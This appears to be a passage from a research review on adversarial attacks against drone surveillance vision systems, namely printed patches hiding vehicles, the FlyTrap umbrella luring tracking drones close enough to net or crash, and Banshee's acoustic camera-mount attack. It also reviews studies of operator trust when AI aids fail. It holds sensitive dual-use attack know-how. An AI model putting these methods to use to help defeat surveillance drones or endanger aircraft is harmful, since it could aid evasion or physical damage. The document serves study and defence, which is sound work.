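Du and colleagues printed their patches and tested them on three real cars. One design was a sheet on the roof. The other was three strips laid on the ground around the car, so a driver can park inside the pattern without altering the car. Strips can work because a detector also uses what surrounds a vehicle. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied which parts of an aerial picture influence detectors most and found that the area around the target plays an important role. They used that area to hide targets without covering them.

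Woo and Lee compared the two designs against YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. In the digital tests, they measured the average objectness reduction rate, which is the percentage fall in each vehicle's objectness score, averaged over all vehicles. A vehicle whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, has a reduction of 75 per cent. The strips around the car achieved an average reduction of 85.51 per cent and the roof patch 72.59 per cent.

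That calculation needs the same picture with and without the patch, which nobody can film outdoors because the light and camera position keep changing. The outdoor measure is therefore the objectness score ratio, which is the car's average score in video with the patch divided by its average score in video without it. If the average is 0.8 without the patch and 0.2 with it, the ratio is 0.25. A lower ratio means a stronger attack.

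Outdoors, the roof patch did better than the strips. In a side street it gave ratios of 0.197 to 0.343, compared with 0.429 and 0.748 for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which people on a street can't control as precisely as software can. A roof patch stays in position because it moves with the car.

Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites earlier work by Du and colleagues and matches its numbers row for row, so these outdoor figures describe video from 2021. The range of 0.197 to 0.343 also comes from the easier of two sites, a side street filmed from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up. At the other site, a car park filmed from a drone at 60 metres, the roof patches gave ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 for the three cars. The white car's ratio was 0.746 there but 0.285 in similar sunlight at the side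 street. Height may not be the only reason for the difference, because each site had its own patch.

Whether an attack with such a ratio hides a car depends on the score a system requires to draw a box. With a ratio of 0.343, a car that normally scores 0.9 would drop to about 0.31, and most systems would probably leave it unmarked. With a ratio of 0.746, it would still score 0.67 and keep its box. The ratio is an average over a video, so the same ratio could result from a car that stays unmarked or one whose box flickers on and off. An operator would be much more likely to notice the flicker.

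### What a control patch shows

A patch on a car's roof covers part of the car, so a detector may give the car a lower score whatever is printed on the patch. Testing a control patch of the same size with an unoptimised pattern shows how much of the effect comes from the covering.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, random patterns lowered the scores by 29 per cent on the roof and 21 per cent around the car, much less than the optimised patterns did. But they also measured mean average precision, a standard 0-to-100 measure of how completely and correctly a detector boxes objects. It fell from 56 to 6 with the optimised roof patch and to 20 with the random one. A random pattern was therefore enough to cause 36 of the 50 points lost, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns.

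Du and colleagues did not print a control patch for their outdoor tests, which weakens the car park results in particular. Random patterns pasted into pictures of the car park lowered the scores by 51 per cent on average. The printed, optimised patches lowered the grey car's score by about 49 per cent and the white car's by about 25 per cent. The two measures are not identical, but a printed sheet of random colours might have done as well on both cars. The blue car's score fell by 79 per cent, which is harder to attribute to an effect that random colours would also produce.

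In their simulation, Shrestha and colleagues gave every attack a control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. They counted how often the model lost a vehicle that it had found in the clean picture, then subtracted the control's rate from the attack's:

net success = attack success − control success

The study tested four detectors, with white-box access to one. The optimised patches made the detectors lose between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent of the vehicles, and a plain control marking made them lose between 1.1 and 4.9 per cent. Net success was at most 2.6 vehicles in a hundred for any detector, and at most 1.9 for the white-box one. With one of the other detectors, the patch succeeded in 5.3 per cent of cases and the control in 4.9 per cent.

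The same patches did more damage to segmentation models. The highest net success was 0.596, but that model was already poor, finding only 27 per cent of the vehicles in the clean pictures. Net success was 0.10 to 0.13 against the segmentation model the attacker had white-box access to. A drone that relies on segmentation may therefore be easier to fool than one that relies on bounding boxes, at least at low altitude.

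The printer's dull colours don't seem to explain the weak results. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found them about 46 per cent less vivid than the program had assumed. Restricting the program to printable colours made the attack stronger on three of six standard segmentation models but weaker on two of the four detectors.

A bigger handicap, at least for segmentation, is that one pattern has to work from every view, because an adversary can't reprint it as the drone moves. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 views, and each patch fooled the segmentation model on its own view. A single patch meant for all vehicles and positions succeeded on only 42 per cent of those views. The need to cover many views may also explain part of the contrast with Du and colleagues, who computed and tested each patch for a single site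 at a fixed height. Knowing where and how high a drone will fly gives an adversary an advantage.

### A physical test with no successes in range

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patches, but stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles rather than real cars. They photographed each model with and without a patch, indoors and on a driveway. An object's size in a picture is proportional to its real size divided by its distance, so a model at one-fiftieth scale, photographed from one metre, fills as much of the picture as the real vehicle would from 50 metres.

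Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched heights in the simulation. In those 21 pairs, the detector found the vehicle in every clean photograph, and the patch did not hide it in any of the patched ones.

A run of 21 failures is still compatible with an attack that sometimes works. To find out how often it could work, one looks for the success rate *p* at which 21 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

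(1 − *p*)²¹ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 0.133

The 21 straight failures in the physical test put an upper bound of 13.3 per cent on the success rate, with 95 per cent confidence. The simulation's success rate for views from almost directly above was 12.1 per cent, which is below that bound. If that were the true rate, the probability of 21 failures in a row would be 0.879²¹, or about one in fifteen. That is unlikely, but not enough to rule out the simulated rate. Three more failures would have lowered the bound to 11.7 per cent and excluded it.

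The 0.133 bound is probably too tight, because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent trials. They came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. With seven trials instead of 21, the formula gives a bound of about 0.35.

One patch succeeded, but Shrestha and colleagues excluded that pair because the camera was closer than the lowest height in the simulation. The vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. This fits the pattern of attacks working better at short range, but one case is not enough to estimate a success rate. The researchers warn against citing their bound as a limit for full-size patches outdoors, where paint, haze and the aircraft's movement also affect the results. They estimate that detecting a success rate of 12 per cent would require about a hundred pairs.

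They also mention two studies that point in the same direction. In a 2022 study, Gavin Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the real-world threat might be lower than earlier work had suggested. Woo and Lee's study takes its outdoor figures from Du and colleagues, so it adds no new physical evidence. That leaves one outdoor test in which printed patches lowered the scores of real cars, and one test on toy cars that was too small to settle the matter. Neither test compared the patches with a printed control, and neither would justify telling an operator that printed patches are harmless or that they reliably hide vehicles.

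### Making a tracked box shrink

Attacks on trackers have produced stronger physical results, though at much shorter distances. Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically. The user selects the person on the screen, the software stores that part of the image, and the tracker finds the best match in each new frame and draws a box around it. The drone commonly uses the size of the box to keep its distance. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away and flies the drone forward until the box returns to its original size.

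*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2026) exploited this rule with a printed umbrella. The person being followed opens the umbrella towards the camera, and its pattern makes the tracker draw a box around a small part of the fabric.

Suppose a drone follows someone at 12 metres and the tracker's box around them is 100 pixels tall. The pattern on the person's umbrella shrinks the box to 50 pixels, the height it would normally have if the person were 24 metres away. The drone flies forward until the box is 100 pixels tall again, which happens six metres from the umbrella. Xie and colleagues designed some of their umbrellas to keep shrinking the box during the approach, so that the drone continues to move closer.

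An adversary might pull the drone in to catch it with a net gun, which Xie and colleagues assume is possible from nine metres. The adversary might also want to shine light into its stereo cameras from within six metres, or make it crash into the umbrella. They count a distance of half a metre as a crash. Pulling the drone in also does more lasting harm than making it lose its target, because an operator can reselect a lost target.

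Xie and colleagues' white-box tests were closed-loop, so each movement of the drone changed the next picture and therefore the next box. They built a tracking drone for this but, for safety, did not fly it in these tests. Instead, someone carried it along the ground towards the umbrella until the box had returned to its original size. They tested four trackers from seven starting distances between six and 12 metres. Every run ended within nine metres of the umbrella and almost every run within six, but runs that began at six metres met both marks before the attack started. Whether a run ended within half a metre is more informative. The umbrellas designed to keep shrinking the box met that mark in every run on both of the trackers they were made for, and the simpler umbrellas never did.

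These tests used the same person and place as the videos on which Xie and colleagues had computed the patterns. In digital tests, the patterns scored 53.6 per cent with familiar people and places and 34.0 per cent with a new person in a new place, on a measure that averages success over lenient and strict criteria. An umbrella with a photograph of a person on it scored lower, at 36.0 and 12.6 per cent respectively, so the computed patterns' effect came not only from looking like a person.

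The most convincing part of the work is a test in which three commercial drones made ten real flights each. The researchers did not know the drones' tracking software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 8 of 10 |

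Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones, which is a serious limitation because an adversary may not know in advance which pattern will work. The other umbrellas serve as a rough control, since their failure suggests that opening a large, colourful object in front of the drone was not enough. A plain umbrella would be a stricter control. The crashes are weaker evidence about the attack's range than the Mini 4 Pro results, because the two lighter drones were only about two metres away when the attack began.

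Range also limits the attack. Xie and colleagues designed the umbrella for drones within 20 metres, the usual maximum distance at which consumer drones follow a person. When they filmed it with a high-resolution phone camera, it still had some effect at 30 or 40 metres.

They also asked 200 people in the United States how noticeable the umbrella was. About 79 per cent saw nothing abnormal in someone using an umbrella on a dry day. When shown several designs, about 13 per cent called the attack pattern eye-catching and only 5.9 per cent found it suspicious, while 26.7 per cent said that none of the umbrellas was suspicious. This is good evidence that passers-by would ignore the umbrella, but weaker evidence about drone operators, who would see it pointed straight at the camera and a box shrinking onto part of it while the aircraft sped up. Operators might notice the attack but not have long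 to react. In a recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro at one point moved forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. At that speed it would cover 12 metres in little more than two seconds.

Some attacks, including this one, are built to pass automatic checks that look for implausible changes in a target's shape or movement.

### Moving the camera to the wrong target

*Banshee*, which uses sound to turn the camera mount, exploits trackers' assumption that a target moves only a little between frames.

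Li and colleagues measured how two commercial camera mounts respond to sound, then reproduced those movements in a flight simulator and attacked five trackers. The attack corrupted tracking in 93.6 per cent of trials. The tracker switched to the wrong person or vehicle in 75.0 per cent of all trials and lost its target altogether in 18.6 per cent. A switch is worse for an operator than a loss, because the screen still shows a steady box around a plausible target and the operator has less reason to search for the right one.

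The researchers also ran the simulator without an attack, in calm air and in strong, gusty wind, as a baseline like a control patch. Wind alone made one simple tracker lose its target in 75 per cent of trials, so a lost target is poor evidence of an attack on that tracker. Switches are better evidence, because wind caused none in three of the trackers and caused them in at most 17.6 per cent of trials with any tracker.

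Under attack, the more advanced trackers, which also compare the target's appearance, switched targets more often than those that rely on movement alone. Li and colleagues report a difference of up to 29 per cent. The advanced trackers seem to recognise people well enough to settle on the wrong person instead of drifting into the background. A tracker that rarely loses its target may therefore look more reliable to an operator but be easier to redirect.

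The simulated scenes favoured the adversary because they contained no other people or vehicles near the target and its decoy, so the attack remains untested on a crowded street. The decoy had to stay one to two metres from a pedestrian or in the lane next to a vehicle. The attack worked best when the target and decoy were lined up with the direction in which the camera mount turned most easily. The drone flew 10 metres above pedestrians and 25 metres above vehicles. At 20 metres above pedestrians, the tracker switched targets much less often and lost them more often. The attack was also less effective when the camera took 60 pictures a second instead of 30, because the view moved less between pictures.

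In physical tests, Li and colleagues report that the attack made the tracker switch targets or lose its target in 95.5 per cent of trials, averaged across 11 test conditions. In ten of these, the drone sat on a platform about 1.5 metres high. Five of those ten used a small device attached to the camera mount, and five used a loudspeaker. In the only flight condition, the drone hovered at about five metres with the device attached and ran its own built-in tracker. The attack switched the target in 60 per cent of those trials and switched or lost it in 80 per cent.

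The 80 per cent figure better indicates the risk in flight, and it is still high for an adversary who did not know the tracking software. But someone had to attach a device to the drone before take-off. The loudspeaker tests show that contact is not necessary, at least when the drone is stationary on a bench. They do not show that a loudspeaker on the ground could affect a drone in flight, where the sound would have to travel further and compete with propeller noise.

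### From tens of metres to two kilometres

These experiments are much more like a drone following someone down a street than one circling high above a road, and none resembles the drone that watches the truck from two kilometres away. Patches lose their detail with distance, FlyTrap depends on a drone that follows at close range, and Banshee disrupted trackers most when people were large in the picture.

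White-box access is easier to obtain for some drones than for others. Du and colleagues point out that a detector may be openly available software, and that an adversary could also obtain a closed one and reverse-engineer it. Anyone can buy a consumer drone and practise on it for months. A detector that an armed force trained for its own use would be harder to copy, and attacks developed on other models may not transfer well to it. In Xie and colleagues' digital tests, the FlyTrap patterns that kept shrinking the box scored only 4.0 per cent on average against trackers they had not been computed for, and the simpler patterns scored 13.1 per cent.

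In one respect, a truck under trees may be easier to hide with a patch than the vehicles in these tests. The tests mostly used cars and trucks in plain view, which the detector scored highly before any patch was added. When Shrestha and colleagues looked at some of the few cases in which a patch had beaten a detector, the score had usually fallen only slightly below the threshold of 0.5, to between 0.42 and 0.49. A truck half hidden by leaves might start at 0.55, so a small drop would be enough for the detector to miss it. An adversary with a weak patch could therefore get much of the benefit of a strong one by parking under trees.

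## What do people do when a reliable aid suddenly becomes unreliable?

An operator whose aid has marked trucks correctly for months might keep following it after it fails, because nothing on the screen shows that it has changed. Or she might see it mark a haystack as a truck and stop using it. The clearest test of a sudden failure comes from chess puzzles, where researchers know which moves are good and can choose exactly when the advice gets worse.

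### A sudden drop in chess advice

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), Chong, Zhang and colleagues had 100 people solve 30 chess puzzles with an AI's help. For each puzzle, players chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made their final choice. In one group, the AI was right on 80 per cent of the first 20 puzzles but only 20 per cent of the last ten. The other group got the poor advice first.

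In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed the data. Players whose advice got worse made a good final move on 69.6 per cent of puzzles 11 to 20, 20.8 per cent of the next five and 32.8 per cent of the last five. The moves they chose before seeing any advice showed no comparable drop relative to the other group, so they had not become worse at chess. Their final moves got worse because they reconsidered after seeing the suggestion.

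Anyone who followed the weakened AI on every puzzle would score about 20 per cent, which is close to what the players scored at first. They could also have reached that average by accepting some bad suggestions and rejecting some good ones, so the figure doesn't prove that they followed it blindly.

Chong and colleagues offer a reason why people might be slow to stop relying on a failing aid. Whether players accepted the AI's suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, and they often blamed themselves for bad results. A player who does badly after accepting a bad suggestion may therefore lose self-confidence and become more likely to accept the next one.

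### How much performance survives

Liu proposes a measure of how much of a person's performance survives such a drop. It divides each later score by the score before the drop, which gives the fraction *p* that remains. The loss in each period is 1 − *p*, or zero if the person did better than before. With *K* equal periods, the preserved function is

FR = 1 − (1/*K*) · Σ max(1 − *p*ₖ, 0)

For the chess players, *K* is 2 and the earlier score is 0.696.

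| | Puzzles 21–25 | Puzzles 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.208 | 0.328 |
| Fraction remaining (score ÷ 0.696) | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Loss | 0.701 | 0.529 |

The average loss is 0.615, so the preserved function is 0.385. Because it is an average, the measure depends on how long a failure lasts as well as how far performance drops. If two operators both fall to 30 per cent of their usual performance, one who recovers fully in the next period scores 0.65, while one who stays at 30 per cent scores 0.30.

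The result depends on which puzzles serve as the baseline. When Liu used all of the first 20 instead of puzzles 11 to 20, the preserved function rose to 0.443, because the players had done worse on the early puzzles, which lowered the baseline.

A bigger complication is that the baseline includes the benefit of good advice. Suppose players working alone could find a good move on 40 per cent of puzzles. A player who noticed the change at once and ignored the AI from puzzle 21 onwards would still drop from 0.696 to 0.40, and would score only 0.57. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from no longer having useful advice, which is unavoidable, and only the rest comes from following bad advice. A surveillance team would want to separate the two, since training might reduce only the loss from following bad advice.

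For the same reason, Liu's figures may make individual recovery look worse than it was. In the last five puzzles, only four of the 48 players with a high enough baseline to analyse (8.3 per cent) returned to 90 per cent of their earlier score. Some of the others may have stopped following the AI but been unable to score that well without it.

The group's score rose by 12 percentage points between the two periods, which Liu interprets as partial adaptation. But each period had only five puzzles, so some of the rise could have come from easier puzzles or from where the AI's few good suggestions fell. After ten puzzles, the players still scored far below their earlier level, even though the advice had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong.

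A drone operator would often have less evidence that an aid had become unreliable than the chess players in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The players chose a move before seeing the advice and received feedback after each puzzle. An operator watching live video usually makes no first judgment, and gets no feedback if the aid misses a truck that nobody else finds. An adversary who hides one truck also leaves the aid right about everything else, so the operator has no run of errors to learn from. On the other hand, spotting a truck in a patch of forest is easier than finding the best move on a chessboard. The experiment shows that people can be slow to adapt to a large drop in reliability even with prompt feedback, but it can't show how slowly a trained operator would adapt.

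### A gradual decline

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, changed an aid's reliability in steps instead of all at once. Participants recruited online judged whether blue or orange squares were more common in pictures where the two colours were split 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50 per cent, which is chance level for two possible answers, to 100 per cent for one group of 40 people and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another group of 40.

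The researchers measured how often people changed their answer to match the aid's when the two disagreed, which is the switch fraction described earlier and which they call dependence. It rose by about two percentage points per block in the first group and fell by about three in the second. Neither trend on its own was significantly different from zero, but the difference between them was significant. The decline in the second group, whose aid was getting worse, amounts to about 15 points over the whole experiment, while the aid's reliability fell by 50 points.

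Participants rated their trust every ten pictures, and these ratings did not differ detectably between the groups or change over time. Holland and colleagues had built on an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues that changed reliability in similar ways. In that experiment, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

People's behaviour might follow an aid's reliability without any change in trust, because they respond to the picture in front of them. Suppose someone working alone is right 70 per cent of the time. Whenever they disagree with a perfect aid, they are wrong, often because the picture was hard for them. When they disagree with an aid that is right half the time, they are right in 70 per cent of cases, and they will feel sure of some of those answers. If they keep the answers they feel sure about, they will switch to the aid's answer in a smaller share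 of disagreements as the aid gets worse, even if they never notice the decline.

This would also help reconcile the two experiments. People seem to adjust more easily to evidence about a single case than to a change in the aid's overall quality, and a chess position gives most players little evidence that a suggested move is bad. In both experiments, people adjusted in the right direction but not nearly enough. Holland and colleagues suspect their participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. With no adversary and 300 pictures to learn from, people kept taking some of a failing aid's advice and rated it as trustworthy as before.

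For a surveillance team, the trust ratings are the more worrying result, because operators might tell a supervisor every week that they trust a detector just as much, even as it slowly deteriorates.

### Carrying on and giving up

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* that an adversary can gain whether operators underreact or overreact. Operators who underreact keep relying on the aid while it is failing. Those who overreact stop using it altogether after a brief attack and lose its help for much longer than the attack lasted.

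Over-reliance and under-reliance on automation both occur outside the laboratory. When Turkish Airlines flight TK1951 crashed in 2009, the pilots had kept using the autopilot after an altimeter failed, and their high trust in the automation had kept them from noticing in time, according to *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (2025). In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) give the example of US Army operators who land the Shadow drone by hand, even though its automatic landing is highly reliable and manual landing involves a long checklist and more chances for human error.

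Lebiere and colleagues used a computer model of an operator to explore when an attack would most change reliance. The simulated operator had to find a target in overhead drone images. For each image, it could ask for an automatic pointer, which appeared at once but was right only 70 per cent of the time, or for help from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds.

The model stores the outcome of each earlier choice and selects the option with the shortest expected search time. Recent and frequent outcomes count for more. In the equation for how easily a memory comes to mind, an experience contributes *t*⁻⁰·⁵, where *t* is the time since it happened, so an experience four times as old contributes half as much.

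The researchers then made the pointer fail on some images where it would otherwise have worked, reducing its reliability to about 63 per cent. They either spread the extra failures over the whole session or concentrated the same number in the first third. The display showed how old the pointer's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. The table gives the share of images for which the simulated operator chose the slower commander.

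| Extra failures | Age shown | Sensors shown | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Spread over the session | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| In the first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |

Early failures reduced use of the pointer more than the same number of failures spread out. Failures concentrated in the middle third had about the same effect as spread-out ones, so the early failures had a larger effect because the operator had not yet built up trust, rather than because they came close together. An adversary who wanted to discredit an aid would therefore do best to attack it while it is new. Under Fan and colleagues' timing model, an adversary who wants the operator to keep following the aid does better to wait until it has built up a good record.

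An adversary could also, in principle, increase an operator's reliance on a detector without touching it, by making the operator's other sources of information look worse. When Lebiere and colleagues made the commander, rather than the pointer, unreliable early in the session, the simulated operator that had only the data's age to go on chose the commander for 10 per cent of images, compared with 28 per cent normally.

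These predictions come from a model built on data from 16 people using a pointer whose reliability stayed constant. The pointer's failures were also obvious, because a false pointer vanished when the search reached the wrong spot. A detector gives no such sign when it misses a truck, so even the simulated operator would have no failure to remember.

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* describes an experiment in which twenty students used a general-purpose simulation rather than drone video. They kept a drifting crosshair on target by hand while software handled alarms, radio settings and fuel tanks. In each six-minute session, the software failed for zero, one, two or three minutes, on one, two or all three of its tasks.

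In the comparison by number of failures, one minute of failure lowered trust, and a second and third minute brought no further significant drop. The students' aim with the crosshair became significantly worse only with the second minute. An operator's trust in an aid may therefore fall quickly and then level off, while the harm to their other work continues to grow. The sample was small (19 people after one exclusion), and each student went through nine sessions with failures and only one without, so the failures were unlikely to surprise them.

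That work also cites an experiment in which pilots in a simulated lunar landing got better at identifying failures as they encountered more of them. If the same is true of drone operators, they are least likely to recognise the first failure, which may be the only one an adversary needs.

Training operators to resist the aid's advice would make them less accurate when the advice is right. In another dataset that Liu reanalysed, 244 people made judgments about art with AI advice that was wrong in five cases out of 24. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those five cases from 51.2 to 34.0 per cent. People who resisted the wrong advice better tended to do worse on the 19 cases in which the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42), because they were sceptical of the advice without distinguishing good from bad.

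Professional experience doesn't clearly solve this problem. In a similar test with 223 dermatology professionals, with an average of 15.5 years' experience, wrong advice lowered accuracy only from 51.0 to 43.9 per cent. When the professionals were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the art judges. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the art judges. The professionals seem to have resisted bad advice more because they seldom took any advice than because they could recognise when it was wrong. The tasks were too different to attribute the gap between the two groups to experience.

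### Recovery and differences between operators

Once an attack stops, the aid is as reliable as before, and an operator who continues to ignore it is relying on it too little. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* cites work by Lee in which trust dropped after failures and then recovered when the automation ran flawlessly again. In simulations by Lebiere and colleagues, appropriate reliance did not return immediately.

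Some people seem to regain trust much faster than others. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people search photographs from a swarm of drones for a human figure while using a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred. They could see only one task's display at a time. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each of 100 sets of photographs and was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. After each set, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

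Chung and Yang describe each person's trust with an equation:

trust = (α + *s* · *w*ˢ) / (α + *s* · *w*ˢ + β + *f* · *w*ᶠ)

Here *s* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures so far, and *w*ˢ and *w*ᶠ are the weights the person gives to each success and each failure. The values α and β represent the person's earlier good and bad experiences with automation. Large values of α and β make trust slow to change.

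The equation described 91 of the participants well. Chung and Yang call them Bayesian decision makers because they updated their trust steadily with the evidence. Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust was very low throughout. The remaining 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down in ways the equation could not describe.

Based on the groups' average values, recovery from a failure could differ between groups. For the Bayesian group, α is 231.93, β is 128.35, *w*ˢ is 2.21 and *w*ᶠ is 1.88. Trust starts at 231.93 / (231.93 + 128.35), or about 0.644, and one failure lowers it to 0.640. Restoring it takes α*w*ᶠ / (β*w*ˢ) successes, which is about 1.5. For the disbelievers, trust starts at 0.18, and restoring it after one failure takes about 3.2 successes.

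With the Bayesian group's values, even ten failures in a row would lower trust only to 0.61. That would fit the slow adaptation in the chess experiment, but Chung and Yang didn't test the equation in this situation. Their detector was wrong about a third of the time from the start, so nobody saw it fail suddenly after a long run of success. The equation also gives each failure the same weight, however unexpected it is.

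The disbelievers also checked the photographs themselves more often, in 78 per cent of cases compared with 51 per cent for the Bayesian group. They would be harder to fool with a hidden truck, but they did worse on the joystick task as a result, scoring 562 points out of 1,000 against the Bayesian group's 695. Their detection scores were not significantly higher. This is surprising, because checking should have helped with a detector this poor, although the scoring also took off points for slow reports.

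Personal traits predict a person's group too weakly to be used for choosing operators. Disbelievers tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less of automation, and Chung and Yang used seven traits to predict a person's group with 70 per cent accuracy. But 91 of the 130 participants belonged to the Bayesian group, so assigning everyone to that group would also be correct for 70 per cent of them. The trait-based prediction may still be better at identifying people outside that group.

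### Fatigue and workload

Surveillance shifts are long, so an attack may come after the operator has been watching roads for hours. The little evidence from drone tasks doesn't support the idea that tired operators follow the aid more to save effort.

In one of the few studies of actual drone operators, Wilson and colleagues tested 22 from the US Army in the Army's own simulator. During a one-hour mission, the operators searched a busy area for a target while an aid alerted them to possible armoured vehicles. The aid's errors were all false alarms, and it was right 90 per cent of the time for half of the operators and 70 per cent for the others.

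The researchers wanted the two versions to produce clearly different levels of trust so they could use both versions in later experiments. They expected a difference of about one standard deviation and found less than 0.2. Neither trust questionnaire showed a significant difference, but two individual questions did. One asked whether the aid analysed problems consistently, and the other asked whether operators believed the aid rather than themselves when unsure. With so many questions, two significant results may be due to chance.

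The difference in trust between the two versions was much larger among the operators who felt most tired. They trusted the accurate aid more and the inaccurate one less than their less tired colleagues did. But dividing 22 people by both accuracy and fatigue leaves only a handful in each group. All 22 also took part in the evening after a duty day of more than 12 hours, so the study doesn't show how a rested operator would have reacted.

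Wilson and colleagues found the same pattern in a longer simulation, in which 131 students each supervised four drones for two hours. The simulation used the same tank and diamond tasks as Lin's experiment but at a much slower pace. The software's recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other.

On the tank task, the harder of the two, students confirmed fewer of the software's recommendations over time, and the decline was steeper with the less reliable software. At first they agreed with it more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they agreed less often than it justified. The diamond-counting task showed no clear trend. Checking a recommendation may feel like extra work, so tired people may stop checking and decide for themselves.

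The students' accuracy on the tank task also fell in the second hour, especially with the less reliable software, and recovered only in the last 15 minutes, when they could see that the session was about to end. After 45 minutes, they also left more images unopened. It would be wrong to conclude that tired operators are harder to fool, because an adversary who wants to hide a truck benefits when operators don't look at the images.

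A failing aid also adds to the operator's workload. In the experiment with the crosshair, eye-tracking showed that students shifted some of their attention from the crosshair to the tasks the software had stopped doing. They rated their workload higher, most of all when the failures included the fuel tanks, which required planning. Disabling the aid on one drone could therefore make an operator miss something on another, even if the second drone's aid was working.

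### When one drone of several goes wrong

An operator with four drones must also decide whether a failure on one is a reason to trust the other three less. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, contrast two possibilities. People may judge each part of a system by its own record, or an error by one part may lower their trust in all of them. They cite a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice in which errors by an unreliable aid lowered trust in reliable ones.

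Joseph Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones. In four of the scenarios, one drone made an error. Mator and Piper say it lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had to report the error and then choose one drone to attack a ground target.

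The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, although it demanded more mental effort than the others. Lyons cautioned that this was a single small study that needs replication. With only 13 pilots, it could easily have missed a modest spread of distrust. The error was also mild, and anyone could see which aircraft had made it, so the pilots had good reason to blame only that one.

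Judging each drone by its own record could be the wrong response to an attack on vision software. If all four drones run the same detector, a pattern that hides a truck from one will probably hide it from the others at a similar height and angle. Liu raises the same problem for teams of people, since a shared model can give everyone the same wrong recommendation.

An operator who suspects that one drone has missed something may send another to look. If the second drone also draws no box, she may take this as independent confirmation that the road is empty, even if both detectors have made the same mistake. She should also distrust every other drone that runs the same software, but not one that uses a different detector. However, she can't tell which drones share a detector from four video feeds that look the same.

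## Does the kind of error an attack causes change how operators respond?

An attack can make a detection aid miss vehicles or mark vehicles on empty ground. Misses make the screen look as if little is there, while false alarms fill it with boxes the operator has to check.

### A thousand frames

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 separate frames, of which 50 contain a truck. It normally finds 95 per cent of the trucks and wrongly reports a truck in 2 per cent of the other frames. An adversary could cut the first rate to 40 per cent or raise the second to 20 per cent. The table gives the average results.

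| | Normal | Only 40% of trucks found | 20% of empty frames marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks marked | 47.5 | 20 | 47.5 |
| Empty frames marked | 19 | 19 | 190 |
| Total alerts | 66.5 | 39 | 237.5 |
| Alerts that are right | 71% | 51% | 20% |
| Trucks in silent frames | 2.5 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Silent frames that hide a truck | 0.3% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| All frames classified correctly | 98% | 95% | 81% |

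When an attack cuts detection to 40 per cent, the aid misses twelve times as many trucks, but its overall accuracy falls by only three points. The operator sees fewer boxes, as she would on a quiet road. A detector working normally would also give 39 alerts, about half of them correct, on a day with about 20 trucks instead of 50. An operator who inspects every alert but never checks the frames without alerts couldn't tell the attack from light traffic unless she knew how many trucks to expect.

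An operator who kept checking frames without alerts would eventually discover the attack. But only about one in 32 of those frames contains a truck, so if she checks 20 at random, she has a 53 per cent chance of finding no trucks, even if she never overlooks one.

The false alarms are much harder to overlook. Alerts come more than three times as often, and four out of five are wrong. If each takes ten seconds to check, the operator spends 40 minutes on them instead of 11. She should soon realise that something has changed, if she can tell that the marked ground is empty.

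### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Meyer's distinction between compliance with alerts and reliance on silence leads to a different prediction for each kind of error. Compliance should depend on how often an alert is right, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is right. Let *b* be the share of frames with a truck, *h* the share of those trucks that the aid finds, and *f* the share of empty frames that it marks. Then

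P(truck, given an alert) = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

P(truck, given silence) = *b*(1 − *h*) / (*b*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

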